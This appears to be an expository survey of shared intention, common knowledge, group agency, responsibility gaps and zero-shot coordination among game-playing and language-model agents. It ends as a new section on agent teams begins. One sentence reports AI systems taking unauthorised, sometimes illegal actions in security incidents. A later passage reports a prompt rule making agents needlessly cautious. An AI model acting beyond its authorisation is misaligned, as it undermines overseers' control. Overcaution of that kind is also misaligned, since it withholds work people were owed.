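In another failure, two companies accidentally used the same radio channels, and a commander's first message got lost. STEAM's leader repeats a message if nobody replies in time. This makes success more likely, but *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) shows that no number of repetitions can create common knowledge when messages may be lost.

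Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends the message "attack at dawn". He doesn't know whether it arrives, so he waits for a reply. General B sends one but doesn't know whether it arrives, so he needs a reply to the reply, and so on.

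Suppose a procedure guarantees a joint attack after n delivered messages, where n is the smallest number that works. Whoever sent the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other general must attack even if the message does not arrive. So n − 1 messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption that n is the smallest number. And n cannot be zero, because B would then not know about the attack.

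Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of *common knowledge*, which is like mutual belief but with knowledge in place of belief. If Eφ means that everyone knows φ, then E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and φ is common knowledge if Eᵏφ holds for every k. They prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack. Each delivered message adds at most one level of "everyone knows", so no finite number of messages is enough.

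Mere belief is easier to achieve. A could believe that they have an agreement as soon as he sends the message, and B could believe it when the message arrives. They would then have mutual belief, but if the enemy caught the messenger before he reached B, A would attack alone. An unreliable channel cannot provide mutual belief that is guaranteed to be true.

Even a reliable channel may not be enough for common knowledge. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and the sender can't tell which. The sender must wait a second to be sure that the receiver knows, and each further round of "she knows that he knows" takes another second, so they never reach common knowledge. With a shared clock, the sender can include the sending time in the message, and one second later it is common knowledge that the message has arrived.

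Working systems usually aim for something weaker than common knowledge. They can aim for everyone to know something within a short interval, or eventually, if the channel is reliable enough. For example, the computers in a distributed database may record the same transaction at slightly different times, so their records briefly disagree. If messages may get lost, the generals can settle for a high probability of attacking together. Suppose A sends three messengers, each with an independent 0.9 chance of getting through, and attacks at dawn whatever happens, while B attacks if at least one arrives. The chance that A attacks alone is 0.1³, or one in a thousand.

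Levesque and colleagues assume that agents can always reach mutual belief, and Tambe leaves unreliable channels for future work. Strictly speaking, people can't create new common knowledge either, because they never hear or understand something at exactly the same time. Bratman's condition of mutual belief is reasonable only if a nod between Maya and Tom is enough to meet it.

### Whether AI systems can share an intention

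Suppose Maya's partner is now a robot controlled by a language model. The robot proposes the left-hand door, Maya says it is too narrow, and the robot plans a new route through the other one. This at least looks like meshing subplans. Several works from 2025 and 2026 bear on whether it is more than that, although they are not about Bratman's account.

The argument in favour starts from the role Bratman gives intentions in planning. A language model might have states that play this role, since Gurnee and colleagues (2026) swapped "repeat" and "switch" inside a model, and these were guiding its next choice. If training on long tasks teaches models to recover from errors, as *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) argues, that ability could help them keep to a plan when something goes wrong. On this view, Tambe's much simpler pilots already had something like intentions about what their team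 should do.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) are right that a model's words have no literal meaning, "let's take the left-hand door" is not a proposal. But their argument is about the intentions behind words, and a robot might still intend that the table reach the next room. Because of the memory limit that Dehaene and colleagues (2026) pointed out, an agreement to move the other furniture tomorrow would survive only if the harness saved a record of it.

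The robot's change of route is consistent with either view. It may intend that the two of them carry the table, or it may only be following Maya's instructions. We could tell the difference by seeing what it does without instructions, such as whether it lowers its end if her grip slips, and whether it steers around a chair it notices in her path or warns her about it. If it did such things in many unfamiliar situations, its behavior would be hard to explain without a goal that included her part of the work.

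Two of the obstacles don't depend on what is inside the robot. Bratman's account requires mutual belief, so its conditions aren't met if Maya thinks her partner is just a machine that intends nothing. The account also leaves out cases where one participant has authority over the other. Most AI assistants take orders from their users, as Tambe's pilots did from their commander. Bratman doesn't claim that such groups lack shared intentions, but he didn't mean his conditions to cover them.

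A harness that sends the robot to its dock when the battery runs low can also make it walk off, even if the model has planned the whole route with Maya. A designer could add a rule like STEAM's that makes the robot warn her and wait until she has put down her end. The rule would protect her from the falling table, but because it is fixed, it would not be evidence that the robot intends anything.

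## When a group is itself an agent

Maya and Tom can carry a table together without forming a third agent. We can explain everything they do by what each wants and believes and by how their plans fit together. The same is true of workers on strike and villagers who cooperate for the good of the village, as the philosopher Christian List argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They may share intentions and achieve something together, but the individuals are still the only agents. Gilbert's joint commitment explains what such people owe one another, but it doesn't by itself give them a way to form new beliefs and goals as a group.

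List says an intentional agent has states that represent how things are and others that represent how it would like them to be, and can act on both. A company might meet these conditions through its accounts, its board's resolutions and the staff who carry them out. Even if its directors disagree, the company is an agent if we need to treat it as one to explain what it does. But it can act sensibly on its beliefs only if they are reasonably consistent, and a group that settles every question by a vote may form beliefs that contradict each other.

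### Three judges and a contract

Three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

No judge has made a mistake in logic, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from the two together. The defendant wins if the judges vote only on liability, but loses if they vote on the two premises and draw the conclusion from the results.

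Legal scholars called this the doctrinal paradox. In an earlier paper, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and another philosopher, Philip Pettit, call it the *discursive dilemma*, because it can arise in any group that discusses connected questions. In one of their examples, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this is worth doing if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. So each premise has a two-to-one majority, but all three workers vote against buying the guard.

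### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. List and Pettit consider any rule that takes the members' judgments as input and gives the group's judgments as output. They require three things of it:

- *universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of rational judgments that the members might hold;
- *anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which judgments;
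- *systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

They also require the group's judgments to be *complete*, so that it accepts each proposition or its negation; *consistent*, so that it never accepts both; and *deductively closed*, so that it accepts any proposition under consideration that follows from its other judgments. They prove that no rule can meet all their requirements if the group has at least two members and considers at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the negation of that claim.

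The judges' votes show why. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of votes for a proposition can matter, so propositions with equal support must get the same result. "There was a contract", "he broke it" and "these are not both true" each have two votes, so the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it has rejected "these are not both true", so completeness forces it to accept that the first two are both true. That implies there was a contract, which the court has also rejected.

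Adding judges doesn't remove the problem. Suppose two more join, one who answers yes to both premises and one who answers no to both. Together they add one yes and one no on each of the three propositions, so the margins stay the same. With an even number of judges, a tie over whether both premises are true is already a problem, since the court must then accept both sides or neither.

### What consistency costs

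A group can still reach consistent judgments if it gives up one of these requirements. A court might give up completeness by demanding a larger majority. With k propositions, a majority of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. The court has three propositions (contract, breach and liability), so each judgment needs more than two thirds of the votes, which in a court of three means all of them. Judges A, B and C would reach no judgments under this rule, because they are not unanimous on any of the propositions.

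The group might instead give up universal domain and hope that its members' views are compatible. Majority voting produces consistent judgments if the number of members is odd and we can line them up so that, on each question, everyone who says yes stands to one side of everyone who says no. The majority then agrees with the middle member about everything. The three judges can't form such a line, because each is alone on one question and would have to stand at an end. If discussion persuaded Judge C that there was no breach, they could stand in the order A, B, C, and the court would adopt Judge B's judgments. But discussion doesn't always have this effect.

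Giving up anonymity is simpler. One member can decide for everyone, or a few directors can step in whenever the votes conflict. The other members then count for less, and the group may lose the benefit of what they know.

List and Pettit also discuss giving up systematicity by voting on the premises only. The court votes on the contract and the breach, then derives the answer about liability. The resulting judgments are always consistent if the premises are logically independent. But the defendant loses even though two of the three judges think he should win, and the workers' company buys a guard that none of its owners thinks it should buy. The members must also agree on which propositions are the premises, and someone who is more certain about the conclusion may prefer to reason backwards from it.

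In practice, groups often face questions one at a time. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to reduce taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If it has ruled out borrowing, its earlier votes commit it to the cuts, even if most members now oppose them. The party can either accept the cuts or give up one of its promises.

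If a later step can revise an earlier one, the members can keep the judgments they are surest of without a fixed ranking of premises and conclusions. They must still overrule a majority somewhere, and the result may depend on who bargains best once the party reopens a question. If the party never reopens a question, the order of the questions can decide the result. For example, a court that voted first on liability and then on the contract, and kept both answers, would have to find that there was no breach, even though a two-to-one majority thought there was one.

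### Whether the group has attitudes of its own

Suppose the workers' company votes on the premises and buys the guard. The company then thinks the guard is worth the lost pay, although no worker thinks so. We cannot work out the company's view on this question by counting its members' views on it. List and Pettit concluded that, in this sense, a group's attitudes are not reducible to those of its members. The workers' judgments on all the questions, together with the voting procedure, still determine what the company thinks, and List and Pettit do not suppose that it has an immaterial mind. But two companies whose workers had the same views could reach different decisions if only one company voted on the premises.

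List also argues more generally for believing in group agents. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that maximise profit, and some international relations theorists treat states as players in a game. If we can't explain a group's behaviour without ascribing goals to it, we have a provisional reason to think it has them, just as we believe in electromagnetic fields because our physical theories require them. The argument doesn't apply to the pedestrians on a street, since treating them as one agent explains nothing.

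Critics reply that individuals are enough to explain what the group does. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, rejects List and Pettit's conclusion because he thinks it relies on an unstated premise about how members' attitudes determine a group's intention. An individualist might also point out that the workers chose their voting procedure. If each of them intends the company to do whatever the procedure yields, then each indirectly intends that it buy the guard. This seems to explain why they go along with the decision, but it doesn't mean that any of them thinks the guard is worth the money.

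Another objection is that members may vote dishonestly. Judge B thinks that there was a contract but no breach, so she wants the defendant to win. When the court votes on the premises, she can get that result by voting that there was no contract. That premise then fails by two votes to one. The court records a finding that two of its three judges believe is false, and we can't explain this without looking at Judge B's motives. Some critics conclude that we should drop the idea of group agents and study how individuals act strategically within a set of rules.

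This explains well how the court reached its finding. But once the finding is on the record, the court may have to respect it in later rulings, whatever Judge B believed, so treating the court as an agent that holds this view could still help us predict what it does. How often this happens will vary between groups, just as how well treating countries as agents worked in Jørgensen and colleagues' simulation depended on the voting rule.

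Others doubt that a group can have intentions at all. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) traces this dispute to Peter French, who argued that a corporation's hierarchy and decision rules turn individuals' acts into a corporate decision. Velasquez objected that actions always begin with the members. He argued that people literally have intentions because they have conscious minds, whereas a corporation only behaves as if it had them, or the law treats it as if it did. Dennett's intentional stance is hard to reconcile with so sharp a distinction, because he also judges whether people have intentions by whether they behave as if they do.

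### Rovane's view

The philosopher Carol Rovane accepts that groups can be agents but thinks List and Pettit's position is unstable, because they treat groups as agents in their own right while still taking each human being to be a person by nature. In her view, nature doesn't determine where one agent ends and another begins. An agent exists wherever there is a commitment to rational unity, which means resolving contradictions, considering everything one knows and wants together, and acting on the result. This always takes effort. A human being may make the commitment for her whole life, several people may make it for a project they share, and separate parts of one person may each make their own.

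Rovane does not think of a group's will as a function of its members' separate views. If the three judges formed a single agent in her sense, they would pool all their evidence about the contract and the breach and work out what it supports, as one judge does when she has doubts on both sides, rather than vote and then repair the result. They would face no discursive dilemma, because they would have one set of judgments instead of three, but within the case they would have to give up their separate points of view. Rovane questions whether the human beings in a group agent must remain separate agents.

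One difficulty is that a commitment seems to need someone to make it, and before the judges unite there are only three separate judges. Perhaps the commitment begins as theirs and becomes the group's as they start to reason from it. Rovane's standard is also demanding. The cleaning robot fails it because, although an arbitration rule settles conflicts between its modules, nothing in the robot is committed to resolving contradictions. The "verifier" in a language model's reasoning also fails, unless it has its own point of view to keep consistent, separate from that of the text as a whole.

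### Corporations and machines

List suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with people in place of electronics. He argues that agency can run on biological, electronic or social "hardware". Corporations and AI systems both combine information from many sources and need the result to be consistent. List and Pettit's theorem applies to either, since the proof doesn't depend on whether people or programs cast the votes. Three programs voting on a contract, a breach and liability can reach inconsistent verdicts as a group, just as three judges can.

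List acknowledges an important difference between corporations and AI systems. A corporation consists of its members and can act only when some of them act, whereas an AI system's designers create it but are not part of it, and it may then run with little or no human input.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which it informally describes as more capable than large organisations of people. Such a collective could be a group agent, but its abilities alone would not make it one. For List, it would need its own representations and goals, and it would have to act on them. A market of trading programs might set prices better than any firm and still have no goal as a whole.

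Fourie classifies agents by whether their agency is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. This gives eight types:

| | Human | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral | Conventional: an adult with moral duties | Controversial: an AI system with moral duties |
| Individual, legal | Conventional: an adult who signs a contract | Controversial: an AI system liable in its own name |
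| Collective, moral | Contested: a nation blamed for an atrocity | Contested: a corporation with moral duties |
| Collective, legal | Contested: a people that owes reparations | Conventional: a corporation that can sue |

The first two categories are separate because something can act in law without being a moral agent. A country could in principle make an AI system liable for damage without first deciding whether it knows right from wrong. Fourie also distinguishes legal agency from legal personhood, which is only the capacity to hold rights and duties. A newborn child, for example, has rights but can't sign a contract.

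The typology is less helpful for mixed groups. Fourie counts a collective as human only if it consists of human individuals considered as such, and counts every other collective as non-human. A team of nine people and one robot therefore falls into the same category as a team of ten robots, although it may matter a great deal which team made the decision.

### Who answers for what a group does

In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the company sloppy from top to bottom, but the law held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List calls this a *responsibility gap*, in which a group or machine does something we would hold a person responsible for, yet no individual is fully responsible. Holding the company itself responsible would have helped close the gap, since a court can take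 a company's assets or withdraw its permission to operate.

According to List, belonging to a group is not enough to make someone responsible for what it does. This is his answer to the objection that only individuals act, so only individuals can be responsible. To be responsible, a person must have carried out the action knowingly and freely, authorised it as a director or owner, or helped to design the organisation that produced it. The same three roles apply to people who operate, own or build an AI system. Even if they are all careful, the system may still do harm that they could not reasonably have prevented.

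That doesn't show the system is responsible. We don't blame a hurricane for the damage it causes, even when nobody else is to blame. For List, a responsible agent must be able to make moral judgments and respond to them, have the information it needs, and have control over its choices. He thinks some corporations meet these conditions, because they have procedures for judging what is permissible and acting on those judgments. He sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet them too, but in 2021 he did not claim that any existing system did.

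He therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives take on full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that building moral machines is too much to ask, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that transferring liability plausibly fills a gap only if we have independent grounds for holding a group responsible. A contract can determine who pays, but we would still need a reason why that party should answer for the harm.

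For some purposes, it may be enough that someone pays for the harm. List suggests strict liability as a fallback, under which owners or operators pay for any harm even if they did nothing wrong. He also reports a reviewer's suggestion that an owner could be liable for an AI system much as an employer is liable for a careless employee. Negligence law judges conduct by an objective standard, so a court could find that the system acted unreasonably on its owner's behalf without deciding whether it was a moral agent.

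Fourie observes that AI systems took unauthorised and sometimes illegal actions in recent security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that nobody has ascribed those actions to a particular company or developer. This may not be a true responsibility gap. People designed and authorised the tests, so we can ask about their responsibility before we consider holding the systems responsible.

Groups that mix people and AI systems have both sets of problems. In July 2025, the Institute for Ethics in AI held a conference in Oxford called *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*. One topic was whether AI systems could be members of group agents, and how this might change a group's obligations and moral responsibility. Suppose a construction company has a panel of two engineers and a language model decide whether a crane may lift a load. The lift is allowed only if the rope is sound and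 the wind is low. The first engineer accepts both premises. The second accepts that the rope is sound but says the wind is too strong, and the model's answer is that the wind is low but the rope is worn. The panel votes on each premise separately, and each passes two to one. It therefore approves the lift, even though two of its three members' answers rule it out.

If a gust then brings down the load, the first engineer and the model were wrong about the wind, and the second engineer was right. We can also ask who ordered the lift, which manager authorised the panel to decide, and who chose its voting rule. But if the model can't make moral judgments, it can't bear the blame that a third engineer would have borne for the same vote. The company may have to answer for that share, whether or not the model counts as one of its members.

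The panel's design affects who could have prevented the accident. As Boer and Sileno argue in *Anchoring Distributed Agency*, the architecture of a distributed AI system also allocates duties, burdens of evidence and chances to contest a decision. If the company had let any member veto the lift, the second engineer could have stopped it and would have had much less excuse for keeping quiet about the wind.

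## Coordinating without prior agreement

The construction company's panel had a voting rule, and Maya and Tom could talk about which door to take. Sometimes two agents want the same thing but have no rule and no chance to talk. When a phone call drops, for example, both people want to resume it. But if both redial, each gets a busy signal, and if both wait, nobody calls. Either person can redial, as long as the other waits.

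In the philosopher David Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, when a phone call was cut off, the person who had made it would call back. Lewis used this as an example of a *convention*, a regularity that people follow because they expect others to, although another would have worked just as well, such as the other person calling back. A convention doesn't need an explicit agreement, because people can keep doing what worked last time.

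Agents coordinating for the first time have no precedent to follow. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central station. Schelling called such a solution a *focal point* because it stands out to everyone involved. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. Random choices would match one time in 100, but people match much more often because they often choose 1, 50 or 100.

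### The Hi-Lo game

Some solutions stand out because they are better. In the *Hi-Lo game*, two players each choose High or Low without communicating. As with the two robots at the doors, each player gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 if their choices differ.

In experiments, nearly everyone chooses High, and it seems obvious that they should. But as with the doors, both matches are Nash equilibria, so best-reply reasoning doesn't single out High, and neither player has a reason to expect it until the other does. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, examine several ways to break this circle:

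- We could add a rule that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed this, but they admitted that it was a stopgap, since it assumes what we wanted to explain.
- We could say that High stands out. But this gives a player a reason to choose High only if she expects the other to act on it too.
- A player with no idea what the other will do could treat both choices as equally likely. High is then worth ½ × 2 = 1 and Low is worth ½ × 1 = ½. But the other player can follow the same argument and would then choose High for certain, which contradicts the assumption that both choices were equally likely.

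Making the players care about each other's payoffs doesn't help either. Suppose each player maximizes λ times her own payoff plus (1 − λ) times the other's. The two payoffs are always equal in this game, so the weighted sum equals her own payoff for any λ, and the players still have to choose between the same two equilibria.

Other theories predict High by dropping some of the usual assumptions about rationality. In *level-k* theories, a level-0 player chooses at random or by a simple rule of thumb, and a player at each higher level gives the best reply to the level just below. If level-0 players choose at random, everyone from level 1 up chooses High. Level-k theories may describe how people think, but they don't show that High is right for players who know that they are both rational. In another theory, people choose as though the other player could foresee their choice, which is much like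 the first mover rationality that led Jørgensen and colleagues to count the two robots as one agent.

### Team reasoning

Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that players can use *team reasoning*, in which each player asks what the two of them should do. She compares the four combinations of choices, finds that both choosing High is best for the pair, and so chooses High. This avoids the circular reasoning because she doesn't evaluate her own choice by guessing the other player's. Ordinary game theory is then the special case in which the team has one member.

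Bacharach's and Sugden's theories differ about what to do if the partner may not be reasoning as a team. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A team reasoner who adds up the payoffs prefers joint cooperation, which gives a total of 6. In Bacharach's theory, she may cooperate even if she is sure that the other will defect, because the pair then gets 5 instead of 2, though she gets nothing herself. Sugden thinks that team reasoning should benefit every member, so a player needs some assurance that the other will cooperate. In his later work, a solution only has to give each player more than she could guarantee herself alone. Even both players choosing Low can meet this condition in Hi-Lo, so this version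 no longer explains why people choose High.

The main objection is that team reasoning assumes the group identity it needs. It shows that High is rational for a player who already thinks of the pair as a unit, but not why she should think of it that way. She can't justify doing so by her own expected gain without returning to the same circular reasoning, because choosing High benefits her only if the other player chooses it too. Bacharach answered that identifying with a group depends on how people see the situation, not on a choice, and that people tend to see a game as a shared problem when one outcome is best for everyone. Sugden held that people do choose, but that there is no neutral way to judge the choice because every goal already belongs to some agent. The philosopher Susan Hurley wanted a theory of rational choice to determine which unit should act.

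Gold and Colman doubt that any argument from self-interest can do this, and think a moral argument is more promising. They also point out that ordinary game theory makes its own assumption about who the agent is. A person's preferences may change from one moment to the next, yet the theory usually treats all her momentary selves as one agent. This reply seems fair, but it shows only that both theories have to make such an assumption. Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022) report in *Testing team reasoning* that group identification is related to coordination in games of pure mutual interest. That fits the theory, though people who identify with each other may also find it easier to guess each other's choices.

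### Private conventions in Hanabi

Programs that learn together don't need focal points. In *self-play*, a learning system controls all the players and improves their policies together. If several conventions are equally good, a training run settles on one, and the choice matters only when the program is paired with a partner from another run.

Researchers often study coordination without prior agreement in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The players try to build five stacks, one for each colour, with the cards in order from 1 to 5. They get a point for each correct card, up to 25. A player can give a hint that points out all of her partner's cards of one colour or one number, but the supply of hints is limited. The players lose a life when someone plays a card out of order, and the game ends when all three lives are gone.

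Hints are scarce, so it helps to give them more than their literal meaning. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example in which hinting "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left. Nobody could guess this convention from the rules. In one mismatched pair of programs, the first used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card".

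*Zero-shot coordination* is the problem of building agents that work well with partners they have never trained with. Designers may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on what to do in any particular game. They train their agents separately, and the agents then have to play together without time to adapt.

### Other-Play and the odd lever

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and get paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1.0 and the tenth pays 0.9. The nine look alike, and the strangers have no shared names or positions for them. If both choose among the nine at random, they match with probability 1/9, so their expected payoff is about 0.11. If both pull the tenth lever, they get 0.9 for certain. Agents trained by self-play don't learn to do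 this, because partners who train together can settle on one of the nine and get 1.0.

Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies π₁ and π₂ with the highest expected reward J(π₁, π₂). *Other-Play* instead maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all φ,

where φ is a way of relabelling the game that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. Suppose a pair of policies always pulls lever 3. A relabelling may turn the partner's policy into "always pull lever 7", and the two match in only one case out of nine. No relabelling moves the odd lever, because no other lever pays 0.9. A team reasoner who can't tell the nine apart would also choose the odd lever, since it is best for the pair among the plans that strangers can carry out.

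Swapping the colours in Hanabi doesn't change the game. During Other-Play training, each agent therefore sees its own random assignment of colours, so one agent's blue may be its partner's red. A rule such as "blue means play your first card" then stops working, and the agents have to find a different one. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better than to use it too, and that no other stable pair of training methods gives a higher reward. The proof assumes that the designers know all the game's symmetries and share no labels.

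They trained 12 agents with each of four methods. Some also had to learn to predict whether each of their own cards was safe to play or discard. In *cross-play*, each agent played with the others trained with the same method.

| Training method | Score in self-play | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
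| Other-Play with prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores don't show how badly the first method does with strangers. The prediction task alone helped more than Other-Play alone, perhaps because agents that attend to what their cards are depend less on secret codes. Other-Play doesn't rule out every code. One of its agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however we shuffle the colours.

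Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. On the same decks, the Other-Play agent scored higher 15 times, tied twice and scored lower three times. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with separately trained agents of the same design, so doing well with similar programs does not guarantee doing well with people. A hand-written program from 2017 had also scored about 15 with people, though with different players.

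Finding all the symmetries of a game is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. They avoid the problem by training agents in levels, as in the level-*k* theories of human play. An earlier attempt at this by Hu and colleagues scored only about 2.5 in cross-play at best. Cui and colleagues trained all the levels at the same time and report results competitive with other methods, including when their agents are paired with a program that imitates human players.

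### Partners of any kind

Other-Play prepares an agent for new partners and assumes that their designers also want them to work with strangers. Research on *ad hoc teamwork*, which Peter Stone and colleagues named in 2010, does not make this assumption. For example, a robot might join a football team whose other players come from different laboratories. The agent usually has some time to observe its teammates and adapt to them.

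Much of this research uses Overcooked, a video game about a shared kitchen. In the version described in *CooT* (2025), two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and serve it. They can't stand on the same square, so in a narrow kitchen they have to work out who moves out of the way. In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing, used the recordings to build a model of human play, and trained an agent to cooperate with that model. Agents trained through self-play scored well with copies of themselves but much worse with the human model, and the agent trained with the human model did better. A small study with real people found a weaker version of the same pattern.

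Recordings of people playing are expensive, and each player has her own habits. According to *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), a dominant approach is now to train an agent with a varied population of artificial partners, so that it learns many conventions. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), the agent also learns a suitable response to each type of partner, then identifies its partner's type during the game and adapts its play. It did well with new human partners in Overcooked, though the method assumes that their strategies resemble those from training.

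*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with varied, imperfect partners and then had 40 people play 60-second games with them. The researchers judged the training effective for human partners too, but scores were generally lower with people than with programs, which they attribute to differences in the players' experience. *JaxAHT* (2026) compared algorithms for ad hoc teamwork in Overcooked, Hanabi and a foraging game, giving each the same amount of computing. No algorithm was consistently best, and modelling the partner helped mainly when the task had distinct roles.

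### Focal points in language models

Other-Play is designed to ignore labels, but language models are trained on a lot of text about which things stand out to people. Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the multiple-choice questions from a 2010 experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Players had to pick any answer, guess what a partner would pick, or try to match a partner's answer.

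The researchers measured agreement by the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer:

CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / n(n − 1),

where n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who choose answer j. If seven out of ten players choose the first of four answers, two the second and one the third, then CI = (42 + 2 + 0)/90, or about 0.49. Multiplying by the number of answers gives 1.96, where random choice would average 1.

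When asked only to pick an option, the models agreed with one another more than people did. Neither group was trying to coordinate in that condition, so this shows that the models' answers vary less rather than that they coordinate better. When asked to coordinate, the models were about as good as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. They tended to choose options in the middle, whereas people also drew on cultural associations. Asking the models to choose the answer most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above. But the index measures agreement only within a group, and two groups can each agree almost perfectly on different answers.

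Giving a model more time to reason didn't help. One model often wrote a longer and longer justification and then chose the first option on the list. Since the researchers had shuffled the options, a partner that also chose the first one might end up with a different option.

### Language models with unfamiliar partners

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models in small games where a bad convention lowers the reward. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, who is behind a wall, can guess which. Alice can signal with a light by turning it on or leaving it off, which doesn't affect the reward. She can also remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, which subtracts 5, or end the game for a joint reward of 1. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10, but Bob can also decline to guess and earn them 0.5.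 With an agreed code for the light, they would get 10. Strangers have no code, so Alice should remove the wall, which gives them 10 − 5 = 5.

Some models wrote a program in advance that could play either role, Alice or Bob. These programs averaged 9.75 when paired with themselves, 2.41 when paired with a program the same model had written separately, and −0.51 when paired with a program from a different model. All the models knew they would be playing with strangers. In another test, where models chose each move as they played, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each invented a convention and assumed that their partner would share it. Gemini 3 Pro wrote that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat, while GPT-5.2 thought that a light naturally warned of a dog.

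GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. As Alice, it removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent. Otherwise it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it was.

Stronger models are not reliably better at this. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it 74 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11 per cent of the time, far less often than the older GPT-5.2, while the much smaller Qwen3-14B nearly always removed it. When different language models play full Hanabi together, stronger models do score higher, according to work that Hayler and colleagues cite. The best average about 15 points, with a more lenient scoring rule and help from a program that works out what the hints imply. Experienced people score over 20, and the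 best specialised methods for zero-shot coordination score over 24.

Labels can also help. In another game with two equally good codes and a safe option worth 8, programs from different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all of them matched the letters A and C to the numbers 1 and 2 in order. Other-Play would ignore the order and take the safe option. But labels and payoffs can favor different choices. When one lever was worth 1.01 and another had a big red arrow pointing at it, some programs chose the lever with the higher payoff and others chose the one with the arrow. Alphabetical order would also fail if only one partner read the instructions in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

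As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree to put a short rule in every agent's prompt: avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention or an arbitrary division of roles. As with Other-Play, the developers agree on how agents should choose without knowing which games they will play. With this rule, all 16 pairings of four models in the cat-and-dog game scored exactly 5, though each pairing played only five games.

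The rule can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, partners can work out a code in the early rounds and use it later. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points without the rule. With it, they took the safe option every time and so averaged only 50. In another game, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. With the rule, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast made the bridge collapse less often but failed more often overall, because each waited for the other to go first.

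## Teams of language-model agents

At the bridge, two cautious copies of the same model each waited for the other to go first. Putting one agent in charge avoids this kind of deadlock. A *lead agent* splits a task into parts and gives each part to a worker, which is a separate run of a language model with its own instructions and text. The workers may have the same weights as the lead agent, but they start without its conversation and have only the information it sends them.

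### Splitting, briefing and merging

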